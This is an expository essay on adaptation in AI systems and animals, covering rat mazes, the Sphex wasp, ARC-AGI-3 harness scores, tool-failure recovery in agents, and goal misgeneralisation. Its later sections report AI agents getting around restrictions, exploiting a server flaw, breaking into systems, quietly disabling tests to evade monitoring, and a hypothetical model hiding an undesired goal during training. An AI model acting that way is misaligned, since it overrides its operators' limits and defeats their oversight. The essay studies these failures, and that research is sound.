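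Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, the components that make up an attention layer, from several families of models. The rest of the model's compensation for the loss was incomplete and varied greatly from one text to another, and sometimes it overshot. One cause was the step that rescales the total of the components' outputs to a standard size before the model computes its scores. Removing a head can shrink that total, and the rescaling then magnifies what remains. This alone could restore as much as 30 per cent of the head's direct contribution.

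Some layers also contribute little in the first place. Róbert Csordás, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts (2025) report in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that layers in the second half of the models they studied, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, contribute much less than those in the first half. Skipping one of these later layers has only a small effect on the rest of the computation, so a model can lose one and keep working without any repair.

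Researchers could test whether self-repair serves a goal by removing parts that help the wrong answer. In the example above, the late layer would make up some of the points a leading word lost, whether that word was right or wrong. If a model restores right answers much more fully than wrong ones, after allowing for how high each scored, this arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. Until someone shows such a difference, redundancy is the better description. Cully's robot measures its speed, but nothing in these experiments indicates that the model measures how far its answer has fallen short.

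A language model can, however, read what it has already written. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers altered models' internal activations to push their answers towards an irrelevant topic. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes stopped partway through an off-topic answer and began again on the right topic, while its activations were still being altered. Smaller models did so less often. Switching off internal features that were active during off-topic text made Llama-3.3-70B less likely to start again.

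This looks more like the pursuit of a goal, because the model responds to an error in its output and returns to the question it was asked. The disturbance was almost certainly new to the model, since nothing in people's writing resembles a researcher altering a model's activations. But the model had probably seen the remedy in its training text, which is full of people who notice they have wandered off the subject and start again.

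## When the environment changes

A rat whose usual corridor is blocked has the same problem as the delivery robot whose door has moved. From the 1930s, the psychologist Edward Tolman blocked corridors to test whether rats learn a fixed series of turns or something more like a map.

### Detours and short cuts

In 1930 Tolman and C. H. Honzik let hungry rats explore a raised maze with three paths from the start to the food. Path 1 was the shortest and path 3 the longest, and paths 1 and 2 joined before reaching the food. When the experimenters blocked path 1 near its beginning, the rats backed out and took path 2. The experimenters then moved the block to the stretch that paths 1 and 2 shared. At the first attempt, 14 of 15 rats backed out and went straight to path 3. A rat that worked through its paths in order of preference would have tried path 2 next and met the same block again.

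The rats had already used all three paths and only the position of the block was new, so this was flexibility. Learning that paths 1 and 2 led to the same place was enough, so they didn't need a complete map.

Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish (1946) tested rats on paths they had never used. In training, the rats crossed a round table and followed a single winding corridor to a food box. The experimenters then blocked the corridor and added 18 new paths that fanned out from the table. Thirty-six per cent of the rats chose the one path that ended close to where the food had been, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance.

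This "sunburst" experiment became standard evidence that rats have a *cognitive map*, an internal representation of where places lie relative to each other. But a lamp near the food had been on in both training and test, so the rats may have headed for the light, which would take only the kind of feedback that steers a torpedo towards a ship. In a later experiment without visual cues, rats still tended to choose paths on the right, the side where the food had been. This tendency vanished when the training route had equal numbers of left and right turns and ended with a left, so the rats that favoured the right may have been repeating a habit of turning right.

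According to *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022), the 1946 result does not replicate, and psychology textbooks appear never to have mentioned the follow-up studies. A recent meta-analysis, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reaches a similar conclusion. One of its authors wrote on social media (elduvelle, 2026) that the most solid replications found completely different results, while those with results closer to Tolman's had too few animals or poor designs.

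People also do poorly in this maze. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, repeated the design with human participants, who failed to take the short cut. *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies* describes three experiments in a virtual copy of the maze, where people either kept to the route they had learned or walked towards the light. Yet people often work out short cuts in unfamiliar towns, so a rat's failure in this maze cannot show that rats lack the ability.

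A study using a different maze gives stronger evidence against the idea that rats can infer short cuts. Dudchenko and Grieves (2013), in *Cognitive maps and spatial inference in animals*, trained eight rats for 110 trials to run through four square boxes joined by alleyways. They then blocked the usual route and offered a short cut, which the rats did not prefer to the other routes. Further training on platforms visible from one another made no difference. In a third experiment with 11 new rats, only those that had already explored the short cut, without reward, took it.

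Dudchenko and Grieves conclude that rats cannot infer a new route and have to learn each short cut. That may be right, but rats are also wary of strange places, so they may avoid an alley they haven't explored because it is unfamiliar. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by letting some rats explore the alley with its far end closed, so that they get used to it without learning where it leads.

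### The wasp that supposedly never learns

A famous example of an inflexible animal is a digger wasp called *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket, leaves it at the entrance to her burrow, goes inside as if to check it, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes inside again. In the popular version of the story, an experimenter did this forty times and she never pulled the cricket straight in. The writer Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for decades.

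Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story back through a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who did the experiment in the 1870s. Fabre reported forty repetitions by a single wasp. But he also tried the experiment on another colony of the same species, where the wasps stopped repeating the routine after two or three attempts. Wooldridge's probable source, a popular science book from 1931, mentioned an American wasp that also escaped from the loop. Wooldridge left that sentence out, though it came directly after the passage he retold.

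Other naturalists repeated the experiment with several species:

| Observer | Wasp | Repeated visits before the wasp took the prey straight in |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, first colony | *Sphex flavipennis* | More than 40 in one wasp |
| Fabre, second colony | *Sphex flavipennis* | 2 or 3 in the first wasp |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham | *Sphex ichneumonea* | 4 to 7 |
| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 |
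| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than 3 or 4 |

In the most careful test, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 different positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Repeating the visit every time was the most common result, but most wasps did not do it, so Keijzer is right that endless repetition is not the rule.

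The routine may also be less stupid than it looks. Brockmann thought that it protects against prey getting wedged in the burrow. Some wasps use the visit to turn round, and would have to learn a new way of turning before they could skip it. Walter Teschner watched one wasp whose caterpillar kept sliding down a sandy slope. After six failures she gripped it in the middle instead of at the front, held it above the hole with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in. That is a new means to the same end, but it comes from one wasp, and wasps that burrow in slopes must always have had to deal with sliding caterpillars.

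Wasps of the same family can be much more flexible than the experiment with the moved prey suggests. Baerends found that a female *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once. She inspects each in the morning, then adjusts how much food she brings according to how big the larva is and how many caterpillars remain.

### Games without instructions

Designers of AI tests can build new environments. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that an agent has to play without being told the rules or the goal.

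In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. It has to learn by trial and error what its actions do and what counts as winning. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the agent has learned so far.

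The designers wanted the games to depend on reasoning rather than knowledge, so they used only basic notions such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity, and left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked whether any games were too alike. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than about half the combined length of two separate solutions. An agent making up to a million random moves was not supposed to get past any level after the first.

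There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for the organisers' own tests and 55 private ones for a competition, according to *Schema* (2026). The score, called *relative human action efficiency*, compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. For each level that the agent completes,

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores nothing. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives a maximum of 115 per cent for a single level. If the human baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 25 scores 64 per cent, one that takes 40 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 200 scores 1 per cent. Restarting a level also counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

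The score counts only the moves an agent makes, so an agent can consider a thousand moves before making one without lowering its score. This favours agents that build a world model and plan with it over those that experiment blindly. A random searcher like Ashby's homeostat would score close to zero.

The baseline is also harder to match than it sounds. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that people can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. A player would get that score by finishing every level with about 1.4 times as many actions as the baseline.

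### From below 1 per cent to 100

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent soon afterwards.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3, gives two very different scores for one model. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that passes each new frame to the model, sends back the model's chosen action and determines how much of its own history the model can access. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. A "provider adapter" uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's reasoning between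 actions and summarises long histories, which OpenAI calls *compaction*.

The foundation released its results for the year on December 4. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with an adapter. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already reported that score in November. On the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first.

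| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, but those scores come from different columns. On the standard harness alone, the score still rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about two months.

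GPT-6 Astra also took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state. These rules work as a world model that researchers can read directly instead of inferring it from behaviour or activations.

### What the harness changes

OpenAI began looking at the harness in July because Sol's low score was puzzling for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. One of the two causes it found was that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

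The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 frames, even at one character per cell. An agent that learned a rule in its first 20 moves would no longer have the evidence in its history well before move 70.

OpenAI then let Sol keep its reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but the foundation's own later runs of GPT-6 Astra also showed a large gap between harnesses.

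Memory mattered more than how long Astra thought about each move. On the standard harness, raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted the score from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent. With the adapter, it scored 98.4 per cent at medium effort, and Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that it still scored 96.7 per cent with reasoning effort set to "none". The standard runs were also more expensive, because an agent that keeps having to rediscover the rules wastes actions and computing.

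The higher score arguably still reflects the model's own ability, even though it depends on the software around the model. The model's network doesn't change during a game, so it can build on what it learns only if the harness keeps its text or reasoning. DeepMind's AdA and the walking controller LocoFormer also adapted only through the contents of their memory, and nobody suggests testing them with that memory wiped after each step. If someone did badly on a maze test under a drug that blocked new memories, we wouldn't conclude much about how well they normally find their way.

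The strict position is that a harness can add its designers' intelligence to the system being tested, and this does happen. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a harness made by hand for a particular game. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The harness contained the knowledge of how to play, so the high score measured the designers' preparation.

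Retained reasoning and summaries contain nothing about any game until the model puts it there. They also fall well short of explaining Astra's result. With very similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 per cent, even on the public games, which seem to have been easier for it. So Constantin's headline goes too far. The harness greatly affected how much of its ability Astra showed, but most of the improvement from Sol to Astra must have come from the model.

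The model with its memory is the system worth testing for adaptation to new environments, since that is what adapts and what people use. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, though even it does not test a bare model, because a model that writes good notes to itself has an advantage. ARC Prize reports the two scores separately because, it says, they answer different questions. When OpenAI published its analysis in July, Chollet told The Decoder (*OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*) that different settings create "a potential parity issue" but are acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

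Other teams have also built memory into their agents. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the foundation's prize for the best paper by storing everything the model had seen and done, and letting it search that record with code. The agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* writes its own search programs in Python once it understands a game. It had more trouble finding out how a game worked than playing it well afterwards. In one run it cleared 143 of the 183 public levels and matched or beat the human baseline on two-thirds of those, but its overall score was only 59.4 per cent, largely because of the levels it never cleared.

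Each game has its own rules, and the scored games were not public, so success on them is OOD at the level of individual games, though it may not be at the level of the genre. The foundation believes that developers' models had trained, on purpose or by accident, on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier tests, and since March anyone has been able to write practice games in the style of the 25 public ones. A score of 100 per cent shows that the system can learn the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle game very efficiently, but not how it would cope if the rules changed halfway through.

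### When a tool stops working

That second situation is common in office work. An agent built on a language model acts through *tools*, which are programs it can call to do things like search for flights or change a calendar. Websites go down and companies change their software, so a tool may work for the first half of a task and then return only errors.

Retrying is often the right response to a failed tool call. Suppose a task needs ten calls to a tool that fails at random one time in five. An agent that never retries will finish only 11 per cent of the time, while one that makes up to two more attempts at each call will finish 92 per cent of the time. But if the tool is permanently broken, retrying won't help, and the agent has to find another route. Repeated failures make a permanent fault more likely. If one tool in ten is permanently broken and the rest fail one time in five, the chance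 of a permanent fault is 36 per cent after one error and 93 per cent after three in a row. An agent that keeps making the same call after that will probably keep failing.

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can find another solution in *CostBench*, a set of travel-planning tasks. Each task can be solved with several combinations of tools at different prices, and the agent should find the cheapest. Partway through, a tool may fail or a price may change. Even without such changes, GPT-5 found the cheapest solution to the hardest tasks less than 75 per cent of the time. When tools or prices changed midway, agents' performance fell by around another 40 per cent. This standard is strict, because an agent that switched to a working but slightly more expensive solution would still count as having failed.

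*PALADIN* (2025), by Vuddanti, Shah and colleagues, measures recovery more directly. The researchers deliberately broke tools during tasks and counted how often agents got past the failure. An agent trained only on examples without failures recovered about 33 per cent of the time. Training on more than 50,000 examples of recovery raised this to about 90 per cent, and most of the improvement carried over to tools not used in training. The trained agent also finds the closest match among more than 55 known failures and applies its stored remedy. Cully's six-legged robot uses its map of gaits in a similar way, and both methods are weak when nothing stored fits the problem.

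The type of failure matters too. In *ReliabilityBench* (2026), Gupta subjected agents to timeouts, incomplete answers, changes in tools' output formats, and limits on how often they could call tools. The call limits did the most harm, plausibly because hurried retries only use up the allowance. Under combined stress, a simple agent that alternated between reasoning and acting held up better than one that also reviewed its own mistakes in writing, which suggests that more reflection does not always help.

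An agent also has to notice that something is wrong. Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, gave models 1,749 requests, some of which lacked essential information or needed a tool that was not available. Every model except Anthropic's Claude struggled to recognise what was missing. The researchers then let a person supply the information or stand in for the tool. This helped when the request was incomplete, but made little difference when a complex tool was broken, because a person cannot easily do its work by hand.

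These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and the agents of late 2026 probably recover more often. They may still have trouble with a tool that fails silently, returning a plausible wrong answer instead of an error message. In *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun, Min and colleagues gave language models a faulty calculator. The models often accepted its wrong answers to sums they could do correctly on their own. A short warning that the calculator might be unreliable made them more careful. Without a warning, a model can discover the fault only by making its own estimate and comparing it with the tool's answer, much as a robot with a jammed wheel compares where it expected to be with where it is.

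## When the ability survives a change but the goal does not

The delivery robot keeps all its abilities in the changed corridor, but it uses them to reach the wrong place, the storeroom.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities under new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) contrasted it with a failure of *capability* generalisation, in which the agent does nothing sensible under new conditions. They thought a wrong goal could be more dangerous, because a competent agent can use all its skill to bring about something nobody wants, while an incompetent one causes accidents.

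Goal misgeneralisation also differs from *specification gaming*, where developers reward the wrong thing and the system exploits their mistake. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that always did so. The agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one, although it could observe that it was losing reward.

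### A wrong goal or no goal

Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal condition. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average over the paths τ that it takes there,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here p_dev is the probability of the path if the system is a *device* (a policy that does not aim at anything), averaged over many possible devices. Similarly, p_agt is the probability of the path if the system is an agent pursuing some reward, averaged over many possible rewards.

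Suppose the delivery robot can move in four directions and reaches the storeroom in ten moves, passing through ten different places. If a device is equally likely to make any of the four moves in each place, it takes this path with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Suppose also that an agent is equally likely to be heading for any of 20 rooms and makes the best move 90 per cent of the time. It then takes the same path with probability of about 0.9¹⁰/20, or one in 57. The robot is therefore far more likely to be an agent than a device, and its most likely goal is the storeroom.

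A robot that goes round the same four squares ten times also misses the charger. A device repeats this loop if it has four particular moves, which has a probability of one in 256, whereas a robot heading for any destination would be very unlikely to make 40 moves that keep bringing it back to where it started. So this robot has failed without misgeneralising its goal. As with other measures of goal-directedness, the result depends on which goals and devices the researcher includes.

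The two failures can also overlap. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. Estimating this is an ability, and an agent that does it well rejects more of the bad targets and so makes fewer goal errors.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and was the only source of reward. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

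The researchers repeated the training, varying how many levels had the coin somewhere else. Moving it in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it more often helped further.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often, so the raw scores are misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The standard agent kept running past the coin, and the small difference may have come from it getting stuck or killed less often.

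Even limited variety in training can be enough for agents to learn the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. Results were less encouraging in a similar maze experiment, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, then gradually enlarged the area where it could appear. Performance improved, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

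"Run to the end" was only one possible description of what the CoinRun agent had learned. The agent might have been heading for a tall wall, but further tests favoured "move right". The part of the network that estimates future reward had instead learned to assign value to a location. So even in a simple game, different parts of one agent can learn different goals.

### Why the reward does not choose

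If the coin is always at the end, "get the coin" and "get to the end" earn the same reward in every training level. Training changes an agent only through the reward it earns, so the reward cannot determine which of the two goals it learns. That depends on other things, such as which goal is easier for the network to learn. Shah and colleagues describe an extreme case, a hypothetical system that has an undesired goal but knows that its developers would penalise it for showing this. It would behave just like the intended system throughout training.

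A few training cases in which the two goals require different actions may not be enough either. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call such cases *distinguishing* levels in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose the delivery robot scores one point for reaching the charger and none otherwise, and the left-hand door leads to the storeroom in one training run out of 1,000. A robot that always takes the left-hand door averages 0.999, which is 0.001 below the best possible score. If the engineers stop training once the robot is within 0.01 of the best score, it may have learned either goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy with the wrong goal can pass whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no greater than the shortfall allowed in training.

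The proposed remedy is to train on the levels where the agent's regret is greatest. In the robot example, an adversary would choose only the runs where the left-hand door leads to the storeroom, and the shortfall would rise from 0.001 to 1. If a policy's regret is at most 0.01 on the worst possible levels, its average regret is also at most 0.01 on any mixture of levels, so it cannot be pursuing a badly wrong goal in any such mixture.

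This guarantee assumes an ideal adversary, a correct reward in the unusual levels and permission to train on them. The researchers compared several regret-based approximations with domain randomisation in simulated mazes. When the proxy was a corner where the cheese usually lay, domain randomisation produced the right goal only when distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of the training levels, whereas 1 per cent was enough for all the regret-based methods. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, domain randomisation also needed only 1 per cent. The 2 per cent figure from CoinRun therefore cannot be used as a general safety margin.

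The best method worked even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing, but it used a program that calculated the best possible score for each level. Such a program rarely exists for realistic tasks. When the method instead estimated the best score from the agent's past scores, it did worse than domain randomisation in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom scored high by chance, and the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

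### What early training leaves behind

The reward can even strengthen one of two goals that it treats alike. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a system that follows one of several fixed policies at random, with probabilities that training adjusts. In their model, the strength of policy i grows at the rate

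wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where wᵢ is the policy's current probability, rᵢ is its average reward and r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Suppose the delivery robot starts out heading for the left-hand door half the time, heading for the charger 30 per cent of the time and wandering uselessly for the rest. The first two policies each earn 1 in training and wandering earns 0, so r̄ is 0.8. The left-door policy then grows at a rate of 0.10 and the charger policy at 0.06. An early lead gets bigger, although the two policies score the same.

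The researchers also built such a mixture into a language model. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to respond to multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded the model only for correct answers to A questions. Its accuracy on those rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 40 per cent to zero, though the questions were identical apart from the label. The model could still do the task, but training had selected Alice. The researchers created this split deliberately, so the result shows that such a failure is possible but not how often it arises by itself.

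Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied goals that nobody had planted. They trained 108 agents to find an object such as a red cross in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. Each test maze contained two objects, some with unfamiliar colours or shapes. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score per object, calculated for each agent, could predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often, with about 90 per cent accuracy on pairs left out of the calculation.

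Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found the opposite in a maze, where an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. The particular objects used may explain the difference, since Brown and Young also found that crosses were especially influential and black was not. A developer probably can't rely on a rule such as "networks prefer shape".

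Values from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. For example, if both objects were crosses, the agents preferred crosses more strongly and learned less about the second object's colour. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young used these patterns to build a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Such a model might eventually let developers anticipate a wrong goal before testing for it.

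Similar effects could matter in large language models, which go through many stages of training, though a maze agent is a very simple stand-in for them. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) links goal misgeneralisation to *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on narrow material, such as harmful advice, makes a language model behave badly in many other areas. Good behaviour can also fail to spread. A July 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes agents altering records and hiding a code change, even though the company had made substantial progress on its earlier blackmail tests.

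### Beetles, bottles and street lamps

In 1983 the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia that tried to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown, shiny and dimpled like the females but much larger. Hatchling sea turtles leave the nest at night and crawl towards the brightest part of the low horizon, which on a dark beach is the sea. If there are street lamps behind the beach, many crawl inland and die.

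Biologists call it an *evolutionary trap* when an animal harms its own survival or reproduction by responding to a cue that used to help (*The evolution of personality disorders*). Examples include insects drawn to artificial lights and seabirds that cannot tell plastic from plankton (*Evolution of the polycrisis*). Some aquatic insects lay their eggs on roads and buildings that reflect polarised light more strongly than a stream does, and the eggs die (*The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*).

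Animals often have to rely on cues. *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* points out that a migrating bird has little time to choose a nesting site and must use present signs, such as vegetation, to judge how good the site will be later. The cue plays the same role as the left-hand door in the robot's training. The trap is a concept shift because the link between cue and outcome has changed.

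The turtle may have a wrong goal or just a misleading cue, depending on what we take its goal to be. Natural selection favoured turtles that left more offspring, but a hatchling needs no idea of offspring. Langosco and colleagues make the same point about people, who tend to care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants. By that standard, animals pursue proxies even in their natural surroundings, and the street lamp only makes this visible.

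It is more useful to ask whether the turtle's goal is the sea or the light. A turtle that reaches a lamp and finds dry tarmac should start looking elsewhere if its goal is the sea and light is only a cue, but it should stay if its goal is the light. Similarly, a beetle that leaves the bottle on first contact has probably mistaken it for a female, whereas one that stays there with a real female beside it seems to be after the bottle's own features. Neither animal's goal has changed, since each follows the same inherited rule as before.

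*Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that learning can free animals from some traps, but that other traps allow only one response in a lifetime. If an insect lays all its eggs on a road and then dies, observers cannot tell whether it would have learned to prefer water.

The CoinRun agent seems more likely to have learned the wrong goal, because it ran past a coin in plain view. But it may not have recognised a coin away from the wall where coins usually appeared.

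### When the obstacle is a rule

Romeo shows the same intelligence in climbing James's wall to reach Juliet whether the wall is simply in the way or her family built it to keep him out. In the second case, his climbing over it is what the family wanted to prevent.

An agent can make this mistake even when its destination stays the same. Suppose builders put a barrier across the delivery robot's corridor because the ceiling is unsafe. The robot pushes the barrier aside and reaches the charger. It has found a new way to reach the same destination, and a test that counts arrivals would record a success, but its operators wanted it to stop or ask.

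Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes real cases of this kind. Claude models worked around restrictions on data and on one of their own tools, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than earlier incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

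Such a model may be too persistent, recognising the restriction and giving it some weight but giving more to finishing the task. Alternatively, its goal may never have included the restriction. "Finish the task" and "finish the task within the rules" earn the same reward whenever the rules don't hinder the task. If such cases make up nearly all of training, the reward hardly distinguishes between the two goals. The instructions may also have omitted the restriction.

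Anthropic's study of the earlier incidents contains evidence both that the models persisted too much and that their instructions left out a limit. In September, Anthropic concluded that its models had shown "recklessness", a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. Claude Mythos 5 still took harmful actions after researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, which is consistent with too much persistence. But none of the prompts had specified which systems the models were allowed to attack, and Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. For Opus 4.7, at least part of the problem was that the instructions left out this limit.

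Evidence from other agents is also mixed. Zhang (2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2 per cent. Some agents recognised the restriction, reasoning that they should not disable a test, and then quietly disabled it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. A model's success rate moved substantially in one direction when it was told a test's real purpose and in the other when it was given a false one. An agent that thinks a barrier is part of the puzzle will presumably try to get past it, even if it gives real prohibitions a lot of weight.

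Researchers could help to separate the readings by putting a "no entry" sign on one of two routes to the charger and varying the length of the open route. If the robot ignores the sign even when the routes are equally long, either the restriction is not part of its goal or it has not understood the sign. Repeating the test with a plainer sign would help to show which. If the robot avoids the closed route until the open one is 30 metres longer, it takes the restriction into account, but gives it only as much weight as a 30-metre detour.

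The remedy depends on which reading is right. If the restriction was missing, the model needs clearer instructions, or training that reduces its reward when it breaks a rule. If the restriction had too little weight, the model needs a larger penalty for breaking it, and training that treats stopping to ask as an acceptable result. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, a precaution that applies under either reading.

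## How the ability is measured

Counting arrivals at the charger can't show whether a robot broke a rule on the way, whether it had practised its new route, or whether a much simpler robot would have arrived too. Testers can deal with these problems by stating six things in advance. For a delivery robot with a jammed wheel, they might be:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Reach the charger within five minutes without entering closed areas. Stopping to ask for help counts as half a success |
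| History | 10,000 simulated journeys on four working wheels, and no program for driving on three |
| Change | The front left wheel locks before the first trial and stays locked |
| Feedback | The robot's usual sensors. Nobody tells it about the wheel |
| Adaptation allowed | 200 trials, during which the robot can change its own steering but engineers can't |
| Baseline | An identical robot with its learning switched off |

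The wording of the goal determines what counts as failure. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a system whose performance suddenly drops to zero may have broken down, or it may have sensibly shut down or warned a person. They also recommend testing faults inside a system, such as corrupted memory, and increasing a disturbance in steps to see how quickly performance declines.

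The largest effort to control for history was SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. According to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), the people who tested an agent before then had often designed it too, so the changes they introduced were not truly unexpected. DARPA put a firewall between the ten teams that built agents and the six that designed the tests. However, secret tests make it hard for peer reviewers to verify the results.

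A test of this ability has to use changes that affect how the task is solved. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) has 40 kinds of altered task in the game Angry Birds, where the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. In some tasks gravity pulls upwards, and in others a fan blows objects sideways. The researchers made sure that each altered task could be solved only by dealing with the change, and that its solution differed from the one for the matching normal task. Otherwise an agent could succeed by a route that the change didn't affect. In one version of the test the agent is told when the change happens, and in the other it has to notice for itself. The second is harder, so scores from the two are not comparable.

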